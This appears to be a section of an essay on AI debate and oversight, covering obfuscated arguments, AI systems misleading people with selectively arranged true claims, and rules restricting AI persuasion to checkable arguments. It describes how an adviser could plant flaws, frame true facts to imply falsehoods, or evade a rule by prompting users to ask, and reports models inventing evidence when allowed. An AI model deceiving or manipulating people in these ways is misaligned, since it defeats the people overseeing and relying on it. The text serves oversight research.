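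The councillor's argument is therefore unstable, and an honest adviser who had no other argument would lose the debate even in version A. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, say the method returns no answer in such cases and won't be very useful if such cases make up a large share of the questions people care about.

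Barnes, who with Christiano first described obfuscated arguments, praised the mathematics in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but she did not think it should change anyone's view of the problem much. She thought the difficulty had always been distinguishing honest arguments from obfuscated ones that look the same. People can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but that means ignoring honest ones too. She called the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, "a bit misleading". Irving agreed with her.

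The remaining question is largely empirical. Barnes thought that obfuscated arguments might be hard to build in practice, or that honest debaters might usually find a stable argument. She also wondered whether the honest debaters in her own experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent evidence. If so, the method would be much more useful than its treatment of the councillor's argument suggests.

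The method also requires the two systems to know roughly the same things. A commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the method assumes both have the same abilities, for instance because they are copies of one model. A stronger prover could exploit a flaw that its opponent couldn't see, so the councillor could not use a weaker AI system from another company as the estimator against an adviser that had planted a flaw.

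A single debate would not settle the question for her either, because the proof shows only that training rewards honest answers on average. The judge could still be wrong about a given question. The mathematics was also hard to check. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the co-authors found and corrected the error.

### True claims that mislead

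An adviser that wants to mislead someone can do so using only true claims, by choosing which ones to mention, how to order them and how to word them. For example, it could choose not to mention that a barrier collapsed elsewhere.

Hu, He and colleagues (2026) automated the technique in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. One AI system collected true reports that seemed to support a rumour, a second arranged them into a series of posts, and a third checked the posts against the records. The posts never stated the rumour as fact. For example, one set described a police officer at the scene when the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* began and later reported his death. The AI agent that read them concluded that he had been the first victim, though none of the posts established this.

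Hu and colleagues tried this with 1,090 rumours and 14 models as readers, and 12 of the models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Acceptance stayed above half even when five copies of the reader voted or another model reviewed their reasoning. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the full procedure succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a single model working from one prompt, so the selection and arrangement mattered a great deal. The readers were AI agents, so the figures don't show how often people would be misled. A rumour can also be true, so the agents' mistake was that they misjudged how much the posts supported it.

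In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI model argue for or against it. They allowed the model, GPT-4o, to lie in one experiment and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in another. The table shows how belief in the theory changed on a 100-point scale.

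| Instruction to the model | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying allowed | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The instruction cut the model's success in promoting the theories by roughly two thirds and left its success in debunking them about the same. Fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false, so the instruction made the model clearly more persuasive when arguing for the truth than against it, which it had not been before.

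Part of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as when it could lie. The share of its claims that were plainly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, so it was persuading people largely with true claims. According to Costello and colleagues, it emphasised suggestive facts, omitted context and placed true claims side by side so that they implied something false.

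The instruction controlled accuracy rather than checkability, and it works only if the model follows it. In a later experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. When the models were meant to promote a conspiracy theory, 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who relied on the checkability condition would need an independent way to tell whether the model was following it.

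Debate does not remove the problem either. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters who reach the right verdict by accurate steps can still choose which true claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them.

One remedy is to check the link between the facts and the conclusion as well as the facts themselves. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports the rumour without the reader's own inferences. When four models were given the monitor's assessment, their decisions improved by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. This test suits simple claims, such as how many hostages there were. But no single step of the councillor's argument shows that the barrier will hold, so the test would flag the honest argument in version A.

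Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in their physics debates, where a dishonest debater could make a series of correct statements with a misleading implication. The honest debater could not object to the implication because the rules required attacking a single statement. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer the statements favoured when taken together, so that the honest debater could attack the implication.

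That works only if an opponent knows what the adviser has left out. The councillor can check everything the adviser tells her and still not learn about the barrier that collapsed. A rule could require the adviser to state the strongest fact it knows against its own conclusion, but the councillor would need another source to find out whether it had done so.

Giving people the complete text may not be enough for them to check it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, the unelected official who reshaped New York. He drafted laws in which a few phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed them could have read every word, but they did not realise what those phrases did.

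### What the condition would silence

The condition would rule out advice that rests on knowledge experts cannot explain to a layperson. A dermatologist may be right to want a mole removed but unable to give reasons the patient could check. Under a strict version of the condition, an AI with the same skill could not try to persuade a reluctant patient to have the mole removed.

Breaking an argument into smaller steps does not always help people check it. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, anything an AI can compute can probably be broken down into steps that people can judge, but there may be far more of these than the AI itself takes. If the number grew with the square of the AI's steps, 10,000 steps for the AI would become 100 million for a person, who would need about 190 years to check them at one a minute without sleeping.

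The condition would also tilt advice towards whatever is easy to check. The councillor can verify the prices of the two barriers in a few minutes. If the cheaper one is unsafe, but the adviser can show this only with engineering arguments she can't check, it could argue from the price but not from the danger. The condition meant to protect her would then push her towards the wrong barrier. Non-experts like her would also get less advice than engineers, although they need it more. The condition would bind only the AI, so the manufacturer's salesman could still make claims she can't check.

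Choices about values may involve few claims that people can check. The adviser could say what it would cost to keep the library open and how much doing so would raise the flood risk, but it could not argue that the library is worth the risk. Some people would consider this restriction a benefit.

These drawbacks are smaller if the rule limits persuasion but not information. The adviser could still tell her that it thinks the cheaper barrier will fail, how sure it is and where to find its track record. It could not use a 200-step argument that she cannot assess to make her surer than that record justifies.

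### Softer versions

A milder rule would let the adviser make any argument if it disclosed which parts the listener cannot check. It might tell the councillor that she can check 40 of the steps herself, that Lean has checked another 100, and that she would have to take the remaining 60 on trust. Under this rule, the honest adviser in version A could still explain its reasoning. But people might not act on the disclosure. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, most participants sided with an adviser they had rated as unreliable. However, people in the study by Steyvers and colleagues trusted a model's answer less when it was worded as uncertain, so a warning about a particular claim may work better than a general one.

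Developers could instead apply the strict condition only when the stakes are high, but that is also when silence does the most harm, for example if the adviser could not argue against a dangerous barrier. The stakes are also hard to judge from a single conversation. A slanted remark about a candidate hardly matters if one voter hears it, but it could decide an election if ten million do.

A third possibility is to apply the condition only when nobody has asked for advice. People treat human advisers in much this way. Someone who asks an engineer for an opinion has agreed to rely on it to some extent, unlike someone stopped in the street by a campaigner. The rule would keep an AI from steering a conversation about recipes towards a political cause with arguments the user could not check. It would not protect the councillor, because she asked for advice. An adviser could also get round the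 rule by prompting people to ask.

A developer could combine the rules by applying the strict condition to unrequested persuasion and requiring disclosure everywhere else. The adviser in version B could still lie to the councillor, but in fewer places. She can test the 40 steps it says she can check, and anyone can run Lean on another 100 and read what the formal statement says. If the flaw is in one of the steps, it is probably among the 60 that the adviser asked her to take on trust, and her engineer can start there.
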